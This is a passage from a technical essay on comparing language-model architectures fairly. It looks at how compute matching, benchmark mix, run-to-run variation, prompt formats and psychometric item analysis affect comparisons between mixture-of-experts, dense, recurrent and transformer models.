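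Fixing the compute still leaves a choice, since three of the five partners use the same amount. The 48B model trained on 0.375 trillion tokens gets fewer than 8 tokens per parameter, while a common rule of thumb for dense models is about 20. An MoE might beat this model only because the model is undertrained. Matching active parameters can also produce a weak dense model, for a different reason. *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026) compares small MoEs with dense models whose feed-forward layers have only 12 or 48 neurons, and finds perplexities 0.5 and 1.1 per cent lower for the MoEs. These dense models isolate the effect of choosing experts for each token, but they aren't a realistic alternative, and the paper describes them as ones "which no practitioner would deploy".

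Counting operations also ignores how efficiently the hardware performs them. Li and colleagues note that efficiency is typically lower for MoEs, because balancing the load and spreading experts over several processors break up the large matrix multiplications that run most efficiently on GPUs. If an MoE ran at 50 to 80 per cent of a dense model's efficiency, its $1.1\times10^{23}$ operations would take as long as $1.4$ to $2.2\times10^{23}$ operations in a dense model. It would still take less time than the 7B model on the same text, though only about a seventh less at the lower efficiency, and it would take longer than the 3B model.

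The formula also omits the compute used to compare tokens in the attention layers. In the largest models that Li and colleagues trained, on sequences of 2,048 tokens, this added about 15 per cent to the MoE's compute and 8 per cent to the dense model's.

### Opposite verdicts in one study

Li and colleagues set out to equalise total parameters, compute and data at once. They trained nearly 200 models with about two billion parameters and more than 50 with about seven billion. They first searched for a good MoE design by varying the arrangement of layers, the number and size of experts, and the model's shape. They then varied the activation rate, which is the share of parameters that are active. At a fixed compute budget, a rate of about 20 per cent was best at both sizes.

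The table shows their results for models with 6.5 billion total parameters. The score is bits per character on held-out text, which is similar to bits per byte, and lower is better.

| Model | Active parameters | Tokens processed | Operations | Bits per character |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 6.48B | 68B | 2.86 × 10²¹ | 0.4736 |
| Dense | 6.48B | 130B | 5.45 × 10²¹ | 0.4594 |
| MoE | 1.31B | 130B | 1.17 × 10²¹ | 0.4703 |
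| MoE | 1.31B | 316B | 2.86 × 10²¹ | 0.4543 |
| MoE, 68B tokens repeated | 1.31B | 316B | 2.86 × 10²¹ | 0.4590 |

With 130 billion tokens each, the dense model outperforms the MoE by 0.011. With equal compute, the MoE outperforms the dense model by 0.019, because it uses less compute per token and can therefore process 4.6 times as much text. The dense model would be the better choice when text is limited, and the MoE when compute is.

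The last row shows the attempt to equalise everything. The MoE trained on the dense model's 68 billion tokens about 4.6 times and still beat it by 0.015. The two models are fairly matched in unique text and compute, but their training differed because the MoE saw each document four or five times and the dense model saw it once.

The dense model in the equal-compute comparison was also a weak baseline. Li and colleagues trained it on 68 billion tokens, or 10.5 per parameter, about half of what they considered sufficient. A dense model half its size, which they trained with almost the same compute, scored 0.4684, or 0.005 higher. Against this smaller model, the MoE's lead with fresh text shrinks from 0.019 to 0.014. In the two-billion-parameter comparison, where the dense model had 30 tokens per parameter, the MoE led by only 0.006. An MoE can still win at equal compute, but the size of its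 lead depends on whether the dense model suits the compute budget.

The result also depends on the MoE's design. At two billion parameters and equal compute, MoEs with activation rates of 9 per cent, 11 per cent or more than 50 per cent performed worse than the dense model. Li and colleagues ran a long search for a good MoE design, but tuned the shape of their dense models using recommendations from earlier scaling research. The comparisons of hybrids with transformers had a similar imbalance in tuning.

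*DECO* (2026) reports that a new MoE design performed as well as dense models with the same total parameters and training tokens, while activating about 20 per cent of its routed experts on average. The models had 0.11 to 1.18 billion total parameters and were trained on about 40 tokens per parameter. The paper measured perplexity on web text and accuracy on commonsense questions, so its result may not extend to factual recall or mathematics.

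### Facts depend on total parameters, reasoning on more than that

Theory suggests that extra experts help a model memorise facts more than they help it reason. Jelassi and colleagues first tested this with two artificial tasks. In one, models had to memorise a phone book during training and later give the number for a name. The largest phone book a model could learn with 90 per cent accuracy depended on its total parameters, regardless of how many were active. An MoE with 42 million active parameters did better than a dense model with ten times as many. In the other task, models had to find the shortest path between two points in a new graph of 50 points. Active parameters predicted accuracy better than total parameters, and adding experts did not reliably help.

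They then trained language models on about 65 billion tokens of general text, and others on the same amount of mathematical text. The dense models varied in width, and the MoEs varied in both width and number of experts, with two experts active per token. The tests covered world knowledge, such as the trivia questions of TriviaQA, as well as commonsense questions and mathematics problems. The comparison looks quite different depending on what is equal:

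| Held equal | World knowledge | Commonsense and mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | About equal | Dense ahead |
| Active parameters | Accuracy keeps rising with more experts | Gains from more experts level off |
| Perplexity on held-out text | MoE ahead | About equal |

Matching models on perplexity, unlike matching them on a resource budget, shows whether two models that predict text equally well have learned different things. Apparently they have, since the MoEs had learned more facts at the same perplexity. Jelassi and colleagues also compared accuracy on mathematics problems from the training data with accuracy on similar new ones. In all but the smallest models, accuracy dropped more on the new problems for MoEs than for dense models with the same total number of parameters. They read this as a sign of memorisation. It also means that leaked test questions could raise an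 MoE's score more than a dense model's.

In *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks*, Nakamura, Ishikawa and colleagues (2025) trained MoEs with 8 to 256 experts per layer, of which 2 to 16 were active, all on 125 billion tokens. With the width and the number of active experts fixed, adding experts steadily reduced the training loss and raised accuracy on TriviaQA and on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of a passage. On the school mathematics problems of GSM8K, accuracy rose and then fell, even though the training loss kept falling.

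A drop in loss is therefore poor evidence about reasoning when models differ in sparsity, the share of experts that are inactive. At small active sizes, sparser models did better on every test. At larger active sizes, denser MoEs, which activate a larger share of their experts, did better on GSM8K and the coding tests, while sparser ones still did better on TriviaQA and HellaSwag. The study did not include a separate series of dense transformers, so applying its result to them is an extrapolation.

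Nakamura and colleagues explain the pattern by the amount of training text per total parameter. Reasoning accuracy peaked at about 20 tokens per parameter, which is about 6 billion parameters for 125 billion tokens. In larger models, the router spreads the same text over more experts, so each expert learns from less of it. Even at the same number of tokens per parameter, models with more active experts reasoned better.

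Several checks support the result. The pattern before post-training stayed the same when GSM8K's training problems and synthetic imitations of them were removed from the training data. It also stayed the same when 128 answers were drawn per problem and the most frequent one was used. Reinforcement learning on mathematics problems raised scores but did not remove the decline, although the pattern changed somewhat when this step was combined with the reduced training data. Activating more experts only at test time brought no lasting gain.

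Changing the learning rate or the initial parameters also altered reasoning accuracy at a given training loss, so experts are not the only possible cause of such a gap. When the researchers varied the number of solved examples in the GSM8K prompt, scores were unstable and fell sharply for models with few experts, so they used prompts without examples for the 128-answer test. An evaluator who tried only one prompt format could have mistaken sensitivity to examples for a difference in mathematical ability.

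The MoE tested by Li and colleagues may have done better in mathematics because it had seen more text per parameter. After fine-tuning on instructions, their MoE with 6.5 billion total parameters scored 15.5 per cent on GSM8K, while a dense model of the same size with almost twice the training compute scored 13.3 per cent. The MoE had seen 316 billion tokens, or 48 per total parameter, and the dense model 130 billion, or 20 per parameter. The difference of 2.2 points on 1,319 problems is only about 1.6 standard errors, so it may be due to chance, but the MoE also led by nearly 6 points on a Chinese mathematics exam. Jelassi and colleagues gave all their models about the same amount of text, so an MoE could not use its lower compute per token to train on more text.

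Training on repeated text did not fully substitute for training on more text. The MoE that had seen the same 68 billion tokens several times scored 24.6 per cent on MMLU, about what guessing would give, and 11.2 on GSM8K. The MoE trained on fresh text scored 32.9 per cent on MMLU, and the dense model scored 31.3. The "strictly equal" result for bits per character did not hold on these tests, although the dense model in this comparison had nearly twice the compute and twice the unique text.

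### How the mix of tests affects the winner

A set of benchmarks heavy in factual recall favours MoEs more than one heavy in reasoning does, but the mix does not always change which model wins. Going by the results of Jelassi and colleagues, a dense model with the same total parameters as the MoE would tie on facts and win on reasoning, so it would score higher overall with almost any mix. A dense model with the same active parameters would lose on facts and gain little on reasoning, so the MoE would score higher overall.

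The mix decides the result when the dense partner lies in between, as a 7B model does for an MoE with 48 billion total and 3 billion active parameters. Suppose the MoE leads by 6 points on recall and trails by 4 on reasoning. If recall makes up a share $w$ of the average, the MoE's lead is

$$6w-4(1-w)=10w-4$$

The dense model has the higher average score if recall makes up less than 40 per cent of the tests, and the MoE does if recall makes up more. Both differences would be real differences in ability. The average misleads only if someone takes it as a measure of general ability.

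Choosing a balanced set of tests is difficult because researchers disagree about what each one measures. Jelassi and colleagues count HellaSwag as reasoning, while Nakamura and colleagues count it as memorisation. Li and colleagues count Natural Questions, a set of factual questions that people typed into Google, as reasoning, while Jelassi and colleagues count it as world knowledge. Researchers can avoid this problem by reporting each test separately, or by using a task such as the phone book, where the answer cannot come from reasoning.

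A single noisy test can also account for much of the difference between two averages. *Beyond Magnitude* (2026) compares a dense model with a standard MoE (182 million active parameters, 777 million total) after about 30 billion training tokens. Across nine benchmarks, the dense model averaged 39.7 per cent and the MoE 41.6. More than half of that gap comes from BoolQ, where the MoE scored 58.5 and the dense model 48.2. Without BoolQ, the MoE's lead falls from 1.8 points to 0.8. BoolQ's questions are all yes-or-no, so a change in a model's general tendency to answer "yes" can move the score without any change in the model's knowledge.

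These experiments show little about whether experts affect recurrent models the same way they affect transformers. In *MossNet*, Tuli, Smith and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers and Mamba models with and without experts on the same text. At about 67 million active parameters, experts raised the transformer's TriviaQA score from 0.6 to 2.2 per cent and Mamba's from 0.7 to 1.1. Both scores rose, as expected, but the models could answer hardly any of the questions. On the reading test SQuADv2, the Mamba model with experts scored 37.8 at the smallest size and 1.9 at the next size up, which shows how unstable such scores can be.

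### Why an identical prompt can get a different answer

The comparisons so far give each model a single score on each test, but a model may answer the same prompt differently on another run. Some of the causes apply only to MoEs.

The most familiar cause is random sampling, in which the program draws each token according to its probability. An evaluator can remove it by always taking the most probable token, but rounding errors remain. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. With three significant digits, adding 0.4 to 100 twice leaves 100, but adding the two small numbers first gives 100.8, which rounds to 101. Software often adds in a different order for different batch sizes, so the other prompts in a batch can slightly alter a model's probabilities.

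In a dense model, a small rounding error usually causes a small change in the output. In an MoE, it can also change which expert the router picks. Suppose experts $a$ and $b$ have almost equal scores and compete for the last available place. If a rounding error reverses their order, the output changes by about

$$c\,\bigl(E_b(x)-E_a(x)\bigr)$$

where $c$ is the weight of the chosen expert. This change does not shrink with the rounding error. With six active experts, the last one usually has a small weight, which limits the effect. With only one, the switch replaces the layer's entire expert output.

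In an MoE with a capacity limit, a cap on the tokens each expert accepts from a batch, the answer can depend on the batch even with perfect arithmetic. Designers often set the limit at

$$\text{capacity}=\phi\,\frac{kT}{E}$$

where $T$ is the number of tokens in the batch, $E$ the number of experts, $k$ the number chosen per token, and $\phi$ a margin slightly above 1. With 1,024 tokens, eight experts, one expert per token and a margin of 1.25, each expert accepts 160 tokens. If 200 tokens choose the same expert, 40 of them skip it. Many recent MoEs have no such limit, including those that Jelassi and colleagues and Nakamura and colleagues trained, so it cannot explain the results of either group.

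| Cause of variation | Dense model | MoE without capacity limit | MoE with capacity limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Rounding that varies with the batch | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Switching experts after a rounding error | No | Yes | Yes |
| Other prompts filling up an expert | No | No | Yes |

Long answers magnify all of these effects, because each token depends on the ones before it. If the chance of a changed token is one in 10,000 at each step, a one-letter answer will almost never change, but about 18 per cent of 2,000-token solutions will diverge, though many of those will still reach the same final answer. A test that requires written reasoning can therefore be less repeatable than a multiple-choice test with the same model. Architecture can also matter in other ways. Merrill and colleagues traced lower scores in their dense hybrid to rounding errors in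 its recurrent state.

### How many repeats a test needs

The number of repeats depends on how many answers change between runs. Let $p_i$ be the probability that a model answers question $i$ correctly on a random run, and let $v$ be the average of $p_i(1-p_i)$ over the $n$ questions. If the questions vary independently, the average score over $R$ runs has a run-to-run standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{v}{nR}}$$

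A question that the model always gets right or always gets wrong adds nothing to $v$, while one it gets right half the time adds the most. To estimate the difference between two equally variable models on the same questions to within $\delta$, with 95 per cent confidence, each model needs about

$$R=\frac{2\times1.96^2\,v}{n\,\delta^2}$$

runs. Take a test of 1,000 questions on which a tenth of the answers are toss-ups and the rest never change. Then $v=0.025$, a single run has a standard error of 0.5 points, and estimating the difference to within half a point takes eight runs per model. On a 30-question mathematics competition with $v=0.15$, a single run has a standard error of 7 points. Even a margin of 5 points then takes 16 runs.

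An evaluator can estimate $v$ from a few trial runs and then calculate how many more are needed. The runs should vary the conditions that will vary in use. If every run puts the questions in the same batches, an MoE with a capacity limit may give the same answers each time and appear more repeatable than it is.

Repeating a test does not make up for having too few questions. In the 1,000-question example, suppose the model always answers 55 per cent of the questions correctly and always misses 35 per cent. If the questions are a random sample from a larger subject, the choice of questions alone gives the model's score a standard error of about 1.5 points, however many times the evaluator runs the test.

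### Calibration, consistency and refusals

The controlled studies above compare loss and accuracy, so they don't show whether a mixture-of-experts (MoE) architecture also changes how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy, how consistently it answers, or how often it refuses. Released MoE and dense models also differ in training data and post-training, so a difference between them on any of these measures would be weak evidence about the effect of the architecture.

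A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 70 per cent of the answers to which it assigns a probability of 70 per cent are correct. Comparing an MoE and a dense model at equal total parameters could confuse calibration with ability, because the two may differ in accuracy. A better design would save both models at many points in training and compare versions with equal accuracy, as Jelassi and colleagues did with perplexity. It should also test familiar and new questions separately, because the MoEs in that study lost more accuracy than the dense models on new mathematics problems. If their confidence did not fall too, they would be overconfident on those problems.

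Consistency tests usually check whether a model gives the same answer when the wording of a question changes. An evaluator also needs to repeat the identical prompt to get a baseline for how often answers change between runs. If an MoE changes 4 per cent of its answers on identical prompts and 10 per cent on reworded ones, part of the 10 per cent comes from variation between runs. A dense model with corresponding rates of 1 and 7 per cent may be just as sensitive to wording.

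Refusals depend heavily on post-training, so a matched comparison would have to give both models the same examples of what to refuse. That might not be enough, because the same preference data affected Olmo 3 and Olmo Hybrid differently. An evaluator would need to try more than one post-training recipe on each model before attributing a difference in refusals to the mixture-of-experts architecture.

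## Same models, different test formats

Even when two models are trained in a matched run, the test may suit one of them better. Researchers can find out how much of a score gap comes from the test by changing the prompt or the scoring rule while keeping the trained models fixed. Since the models stay the same, any change in their scores comes from the format.

A new format may help or harm every model, which is why the quantity of interest is the change in the gap. Let $s_T(f)$ and $s_R(f)$ be the scores of a transformer and a recurrent model in format $f$, so that the gap is $G(f)=s_T(f)-s_R(f)$. Switching to format $g$ reduces the gap by

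$$G(f)-G(g)=\bigl[s_R(g)-s_R(f)\bigr]-\bigl[s_T(g)-s_T(f)\bigr]$$

The recurrent model's gain minus the transformer's gain is the change in the gap between them when the format changes. If both formats test the same construct and the gap changes, at least one format mismeasured the difference between the models, but the calculation doesn't show which. The result is also unreliable when a model scores near guessing level or near 100 per cent, where the score can hardly move any further.

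### MMLU in three formats

Waleffe and colleagues ran this experiment on their transformer, Mamba and Mamba-2 models, all trained the same way on 1.1 trillion tokens. They used MMLU, a set of exam questions with four options each, in letter format, cloze format and an intermediate format, where the prompt lists the options but the evaluator scores the full text of each answer. The table gives accuracy in per cent, and the last column is the transformer's lead over Mamba-2.

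| Format | Solved examples | Transformer | Mamba | Mamba-2 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter | 0 | 38.3 | 28.6 | 28.9 | 9.4 |
| Letter | 5 | 46.3 | 28.0 | 29.2 | 17.1 |
| Options listed, answer text scored | 0 | 33.5 | 27.4 | 28.5 | 5.0 |
| Options listed, answer text scored | 5 | 46.6 | 29.2 | 30.7 | 16.0 |
| Cloze | 0 | 37.3 | 38.3 | 37.7 | −0.4 |
| Cloze | 5 | 39.2 | 39.3 | 38.2 | 1.1 |

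With five solved examples, switching from letter to cloze format reduces the transformer's lead over Mamba-2 from 17.1 points to 1.1. MMLU has about 14,000 questions, so a 1.1-point gap could be chance. Of the 16-point reduction, 9 points come from Mamba-2 doing better and 7 from the transformer doing worse. Without examples, the reduction is only 9.8 points, but 8.7 of those come from Mamba-2 doing better. The results without examples are therefore better evidence that the letter format holds Mamba-2 back, because very little of the reduction comes from the transformer doing worse.

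The letters do not seem to be the main obstacle, because with five examples the gap was still 16.0 points in the intermediate version, where the evaluator scored answer texts. Waleffe and colleagues suspect that pure state-space models cannot route knowledge about each answer into a single answer token. This would explain the letter-format scores, but in the intermediate version no single token has to carry the answer. Mamba-2 also scored 7.5 points lower with the options in the prompt than without them, although it could in principle have ignored them. The experiment does not test why, but listing the options may make all four texts likely continuations, because they have just appeared in the prompt, and so obscure the smaller differences that come from knowledge.

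The same pattern may explain why recurrent models do well on many other multiple-choice benchmarks. In *Understanding the Skill Gap in Recurrent Language Models*, Bick, Xing and Gu (2025) point out that tests such as ARC and HellaSwag score full answer texts, whereas letter-format MMLU also requires retrieval. They trace retrieval to a few components of the network.

### Is cloze the fairer version?

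Waleffe and colleagues conclude that the state-space models contain the same knowledge as the transformer but need more training to learn the multiple-choice format. The second part has good support. In the longer training run, Mamba-2 nearly caught up with the transformer in letter format. Its five-example score was 19.5 points higher than in the shorter run, but its average on five benchmarks without answer letters was only 2.1 points higher. A large increase in knowledge would probably have raised that average more, so most of the 19.5 points probably came from learning the format. Cloze scores for the longer-trained models would test this more directly, but Waleffe and colleagues report them only for the shorter run.

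The evidence that the models have equal knowledge is weaker, because cloze format lowers the transformer's score. A model that sees the options can compare them and rule some out. One MMLU question asks for the central node of a wireless network and offers "WPA", "Access Point", "WAP" and "Access Port". In cloze format the model rates each answer separately, so "WAP" competes with "Access Point", which it can stand for, and a model that knows the subject can still get the question wrong. Equal cloze scores could therefore mean that the models know the same amount, or that the transformer knows more but the format doesn't show it.

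The number of solved examples in the prompt also affects the ranking. After training on 3.5 trillion tokens, the transformer led Mamba-2 by 1.4 points with five examples, but Mamba-2 led by 1.6 points with none. The examples raised the transformer's score by 4.4 points, the hybrid's by 2.1 and Mamba-2's by 1.5. The transformer may well be better at learning from examples, which is a real ability, but a comparison of how much law or chemistry the models have learned should not depend on it.

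### Reading the prompt twice

In cloze format, the recurrent model no longer has to handle a list of options. Another approach keeps the task unchanged but puts both the document and the question in the prompt twice, which in theory reduces the memory a recurrent model needs. In *Just read twice*, Arora and colleagues tested this on two tasks of extracting facts from documents (FDA and SWDE) and four of answering questions about a passage.

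The paper reports an average gain of 11.0 points across 16 recurrent models, but its results table contains 14 recurrent models and two transformers, and 11.0 is the average for all 16. The recurrent models gained 11.3 points on average and the transformers 9.3. The next table shows the effect on a transformer and a Mamba model, each with 1.3 billion parameters and trained on the same 50 billion tokens.

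| Task | Transformer, once | Transformer, twice | Mamba, once | Mamba, twice | Gap, once | Gap, twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDA | 83.7 | 89.2 | 41.9 | 55.7 | 41.8 | 33.5 |
| SWDE | 50.8 | 65.0 | 32.6 | 45.4 | 18.2 | 19.6 |
| Natural Questions | 32.8 | 37.5 | 26.9 | 33.9 | 5.9 | 3.6 |
| SQuAD | 41.1 | 58.1 | 31.5 | 53.5 | 9.6 | 4.6 |
| TriviaQA | 56.6 | 58.8 | 54.9 | 56.7 | 1.7 | 2.1 |
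| DROP | 21.5 | 37.9 | 20.4 | 33.8 | 1.1 | 4.1 |
| Average | 47.8 | 57.8 | 34.7 | 46.5 | 13.1 | 11.3 |

The second reading raised Mamba's score by 11.8 points and the transformer's by 10.0, so the gap between them shrank by only 1.8 points. Someone who tested only Mamba might have credited the second reading with fixing a weakness of recurrent models. The gap shrank on three tasks and widened on the other three. The largest reduction was on FDA, where the transformer already scored 84 per cent and had little room to improve. For versions of the two models trained on 10 billion tokens, the average gap shrank more, from 17.4 to 12.9 points.

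Repeating the prompt helps a transformer because it too reads from left to right. If the document comes before the question, the vectors the model stores for the document cannot take the question into account. Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2025), in *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs*, tested repetition on seven widely used models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the mixture-of-experts transformer DeepSeek V3. Repetition gave a statistically significant improvement in 47 of 70 combinations of model and benchmark, and a significant loss in none. At their threshold, chance alone would produce about seven significant results, split evenly between gains and losses. Padding the prompt to the same length with full stops did not help, so the benefit came from the repeated content.

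The effect nearly vanished when Leviathan and colleagues asked the models to reason step by step. They found 5 gains, 1 loss and no significant difference in the other 22 combinations. They note that reasoning often starts by restating the request. A recurrent model may benefit less from restating the request, since it can restate only what remains in its state.

Arora and colleagues also compare recurrent models that read the prompt twice with a transformer that reads it once. Mamba then scores 46.5 against the transformer's 47.8, and Based, another model with a fixed-size memory, scores 51.8. They justify the extra reading on the grounds that it takes little computing time. On a prompt of 32,768 tokens, Based processed two copies 11.9 times as fast as a standard attention program processed one. This is a reasonable way to compare models under a time limit. But the accuracy figures come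 from prompts of at most 1,000 tokens, or 2,000 when repeated, so the study doesn't show that the accuracy holds at 32,768 tokens.

### The phone book

The remaining 11.3-point gap could reflect weak recall, but question answering also requires a model to understand the question. Phonebook, a lookup task from *Repeat After Me*, removes most of that requirement. The prompt lists random names and phone numbers, shows two solved lookups and asks for a third person's number. Waleffe and colleagues' transformer answered almost every prompt correctly up to 4,096 tokens, the length it was trained on. Mamba and Mamba-2 started to make mistakes on prompts longer than about 500 tokens.

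Unlike the MMLU gap, the gap on the phone-book test remained after longer training. After training on 3.5 trillion tokens, Mamba-2 still could not answer reliably when the phone book was longer than 1,000 tokens. The hybrid, with only four attention layers, answered perfectly up to 5,500 tokens. After further training on long inputs, it handled phone books of more than 150,000 tokens.

Waleffe and colleagues found that the wrong answers usually shared several digits with the right number, in the right places. Scoring only complete numbers makes this gradual loss of detail look abrupt. If a model gets each digit right 90 per cent of the time, it gets 48 per cent of seven-digit numbers entirely right. At 70 per cent per digit, it gets 8 per cent entirely right. Lindqvist and Orvieto observed something similar in a small model built from Kimi Delta Attention (KDA), the recurrent layer used in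 Kimi Linear. It produced the complete answer in 46 per cent of tests that hide an item in a long text. When the evaluator supplied the correct preceding tokens at each step, the model correctly predicted 92 per cent of the answer's tokens, though on a slightly smaller set of tasks.

Partial credit therefore shows more clearly how recall fails. The failure is still real, not an artefact of the test, because someone who dials a nearly correct number reaches the wrong person.

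Reversing the order of the prompt is a stronger test. The prompt names the person before the phone book and asks for the number again at the end, so the model has to keep only one entry. Mamba and Mamba-2 did better, but their accuracy still declined well before 4,096 tokens. A single phone number takes up a tiny part of their state, so lack of space cannot be the reason. Apparently, they had not learned to pick out the entry they needed and hold on to it. Waleffe and colleagues expect fine-tuning on the task to help, and the small Mamba models in *Repeat After Me*, which were trained on lookup, mastered the reversed order. The failure of these two trained models therefore does not establish a limit of the architecture.

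### Question first or text first

*RWKV* (2023), by Peng and colleagues, compares a 14-billion-parameter recurrent model with ChatGPT and GPT-4, using prompts that other researchers had selected because ChatGPT responded to them properly. On RTE, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, ChatGPT scored 88.1 with the original prompt, and the recurrent model scored 44.2, no better than guessing. When Peng and colleagues moved the question in front of the two sentences, the recurrent model's score rose to 74.8.

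We can't tell how much the new prompt narrowed the 44-point gap, because Peng and colleagues do not report ChatGPT's score with it. The 13-point gap compares the other model's score on the new prompt with ChatGPT's score on the old one. The new prompt also changed the wording of the question. The old prompt asked whether the hypothesis was "logically connected" with the premise, while the new one asked directly about entailment, which is what the test measures. Adapting the prompt raised the score by 2.7 points on a second task and 1.4 points on a third, and made no difference on a fourth. One large improvement in four tasks is weak support for the general advice to put the question first.

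That advice could also put transformers at a disadvantage. *Lost in the Prompt Order* (2026) reports that, across many models and datasets, scores on multiple-choice reading tests were more than 14 points higher when the passage came before the question and options than when it came after them. The study attributes this to causal attention. If the options come first, the model processes them without having seen the passage. A test that put everything but the passage first might therefore narrow the gap partly by lowering the transformer's score.

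The position of the relevant text in a long prompt also matters. *Maximally-Informative Retrieval for State Space Model Generation* (2025) gave Mamba-2 models several documents followed by a question. On MuSiQue questions, the documents lowered the 2.7-billion-parameter model's loss on the correct answer by 1.19 when the most relevant ones came last and by 0.33 when they came first. On MS MARCO, the order made almost no difference (0.90 against 0.85). The experiment did not include a transformer, so it does not show whether these models are more sensitive to order than a transformer.

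*Mixing Matters* (Behera, Solanki and Anand, 2026) compared transformers with state-space models by moving one relevant document through ten positions among the same nine irrelevant ones, with the question at the end. Pythia, a transformer with 2.8 billion parameters, was 5.2 points more accurate when the document came at the beginning than when it was in the middle (95 per cent interval 3.2 to 7.2). Mamba and Mamba-2, state-space models of similar size, showed no such advantage. All three models did better when the document came last.

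This pattern depended on the prompt, so it can't be attributed to architecture alone. In a smaller test with 200 questions, asking the question both before and after the documents gave the state-space model a 10.3-point advantage at the beginning, where it previously had none, probably because it could then use the question to pick out relevant information as it processed the documents. A different prompt template reduced the transformer's advantage from 7.0 points to 0.5. Behera and colleagues call their results exploratory and have set aside 1,855 questions for a later confirmatory test.

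There is less evidence for hybrids. Behera and colleagues tested NVIDIA's matched pair, the pure Mamba-2 model and the hybrid. The hybrid's advantage at the beginning was 1.9 points larger than the pure model's, but the interval, −0.6 to 4.4, includes zero. Nemotron-H, a newer NVIDIA hybrid, and two recent transformers all did better when the document came first than when it was in the middle. These three models differ in too many other ways to say what caused their differences. The experiment also doesn't show whether the letter format still lowers newer hybrids' scores. Running the three MMLU formats on them would test this and requires no training.

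### A prompt that widens the gap

A format that helps every model can also reveal a difference that the standard format hides. Lindqvist and Orvieto trained a transformer and a KDA model, each with about 340 million parameters, using the same recipe, and tested both on questions about a document. The standard prompt ends with an unfinished sentence, such as one that stops just before naming the singer who played the Goblin King in *Labyrinth*. A second version replaces this sentence with the four words just before the answer in the document, here "Goblin King (played by". The table gives accuracy in per cent.

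| Task | Transformer, standard | KDA, standard | Gap | Transformer, exact cue | KDA, exact cue | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 19.7 | 22.0 | −2.3 | 67.8 | 57.5 | 10.3 |
| TriviaQA | 44.0 | 42.7 | 1.3 | 83.6 | 69.8 | 13.8 |
| Natural Questions | 23.4 | 15.3 | 8.1 | 49.4 | 19.1 | 30.3 |
| SWDE | 54.8 | 29.6 | 25.2 | 65.6 | 36.1 | 29.5 |
| FDA | 52.7 | 9.5 | 43.2 | 70.2 | 10.5 | 59.7 |

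Both models did better with the exact cue on every task, but the transformer gained more, and on DROP it overtook the other model. When Lindqvist and Orvieto removed the document and left only the cue, neither model scored above 7.2 per cent, so both had been taking their answers from the document.

Another control shows why the models looked so similar on TriviaQA with the standard prompt. Lindqvist and Orvieto replaced each answer in the document with random words, such as "Syrup Check" for David Bowie. With the standard prompt, the transformer gave the replacement in 16 per cent of cases and KDA in 14 per cent. With the exact cue, the figures were 74 and 60 per cent. The standard prompt rarely led either model to copy from the document, so it was a poor test of which copied better.

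Which gap is the right one depends on the ability being measured. If that ability is recall, understanding the question is an extra demand, and the exact cue removes much of it. But understanding is part of the ability to answer a reader's questions, and the two models were about equal on TriviaQA. An exact cue also suits attention particularly well, because induction heads match a phrase with its earlier occurrence.

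Training can also change the recall gap that the cue exposes. Lindqvist and Orvieto trained another KDA model on text with repeated sentences, giving extra weight to tokens that are easier to predict from a long context. With the standard prompt, its average on SWDE and FDA rose from 21.0 to 48.9 per cent, close to the ordinary transformer's 52.1. But the transformer also improved, to 65.4, when they used the same method for the last fifth of its training. Like repeated prompts, the method was aimed at recurrent models but helped transformers too.

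### When a test may be adapted

Existing prompts can favour one architecture over another. Waleffe and colleagues point out that most of their long-text tasks use prompts from LongBench, which its designers optimised for transformers. On the MuSiQue questions, small changes to the prompt moved their hybrid's score between 10.6 and 16.2 and the transformer's between 15.3 and 17.7. The published scores are 17.7 for the transformer, its best with any prompt, and 15.2 for the hybrid, which scored higher with a different prompt. Using each model's best prompt would reduce the gap to 1.5 points.

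Letting each model use its own best format is defensible, but it measures something different from a test under identical conditions. On MMLU after 1.1 trillion tokens, the transformer's best score is 46.6 and Mamba-2's is 38.2, a gap of 8.5 points. That gap is about halfway between those in the letter and cloze formats. This approach counts the transformer's ability to compare options without penalising Mamba-2 for doing worse when the options are listed. To keep luck from deciding the result, evaluators should try the same list of formats on every model, choose the best for each on one set of questions and report scores on another.

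An adaptation removes a test artefact if it removes a demand the test isn't meant to measure and the weaker model improves without a matching loss in the stronger one. When MMLU is used to test knowledge, switching to cloze format without examples meets this standard. With five examples, only about half of the reduction in the gap between models meets it. Repeating the prompt is good practice for all models, but it leaves most of the recall gap in place. Phonebook is meant to test recall, so reversing its prompt makes the task easier and does not correct the original score. A failure that persists with the reversed prompt is better evidence of a real weakness.

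The fair format also depends on how the model will be used. A company that writes its own prompts can put the question first or send everything twice, so a test adapted in these ways predicts the performance it will get, provided that the results include the extra computation. A chatbot's users will paste in a contract and then think of a question, so the fair test for them puts the question last, even though that order favours attention-based models.

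## Statistical checks that an item measures the same thing in every architecture

Changing a test's format shows how the test as a whole works for two architectures, but not which questions cause any difference. Educational testers have standard methods for finding such questions in exams that different groups of students take. *Large language model psychometrics* (Ye, Jin and colleagues, 2025) reviews attempts to apply these methods to language models. A test has measurement invariance if it measures the same construct in the same way in every group. An item shows differential item functioning (DIF) if it is harder for members of one group than for equally able members of another.

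A gap in average scores is not DIF, because one group may know more. To allow for this, *Gender Fairness within the Force Concept Inventory* (2017) compares men and women who had the same total score on a physics test. Eight questions showed large DIF, and six of those were harder for the women.

### Ability, difficulty and anchors

Item response theory estimates a test taker's ability from the pattern of right and wrong answers. In its two-parameter formula, a test taker of ability $\theta$ answers an item of difficulty $b$ correctly with probability

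$$P(\text{correct})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-a(\theta-b)}}$$

The discrimination $a$ sets how steeply the probability of a correct answer rises with ability. Ability and difficulty are measured in logits, the natural logarithm of the odds of a correct answer. With $a=1$, a model whose ability equals the item's difficulty has a probability of 0.50. If the item is 1.14 logits harder for recurrent models, an equally able recurrent model has a probability of $1/(1+e^{1.14})$, or 0.24. The same shift has less effect on an easy item, where a model whose ability is 3 logits above the difficulty drops only from 0.95 to 0.87.

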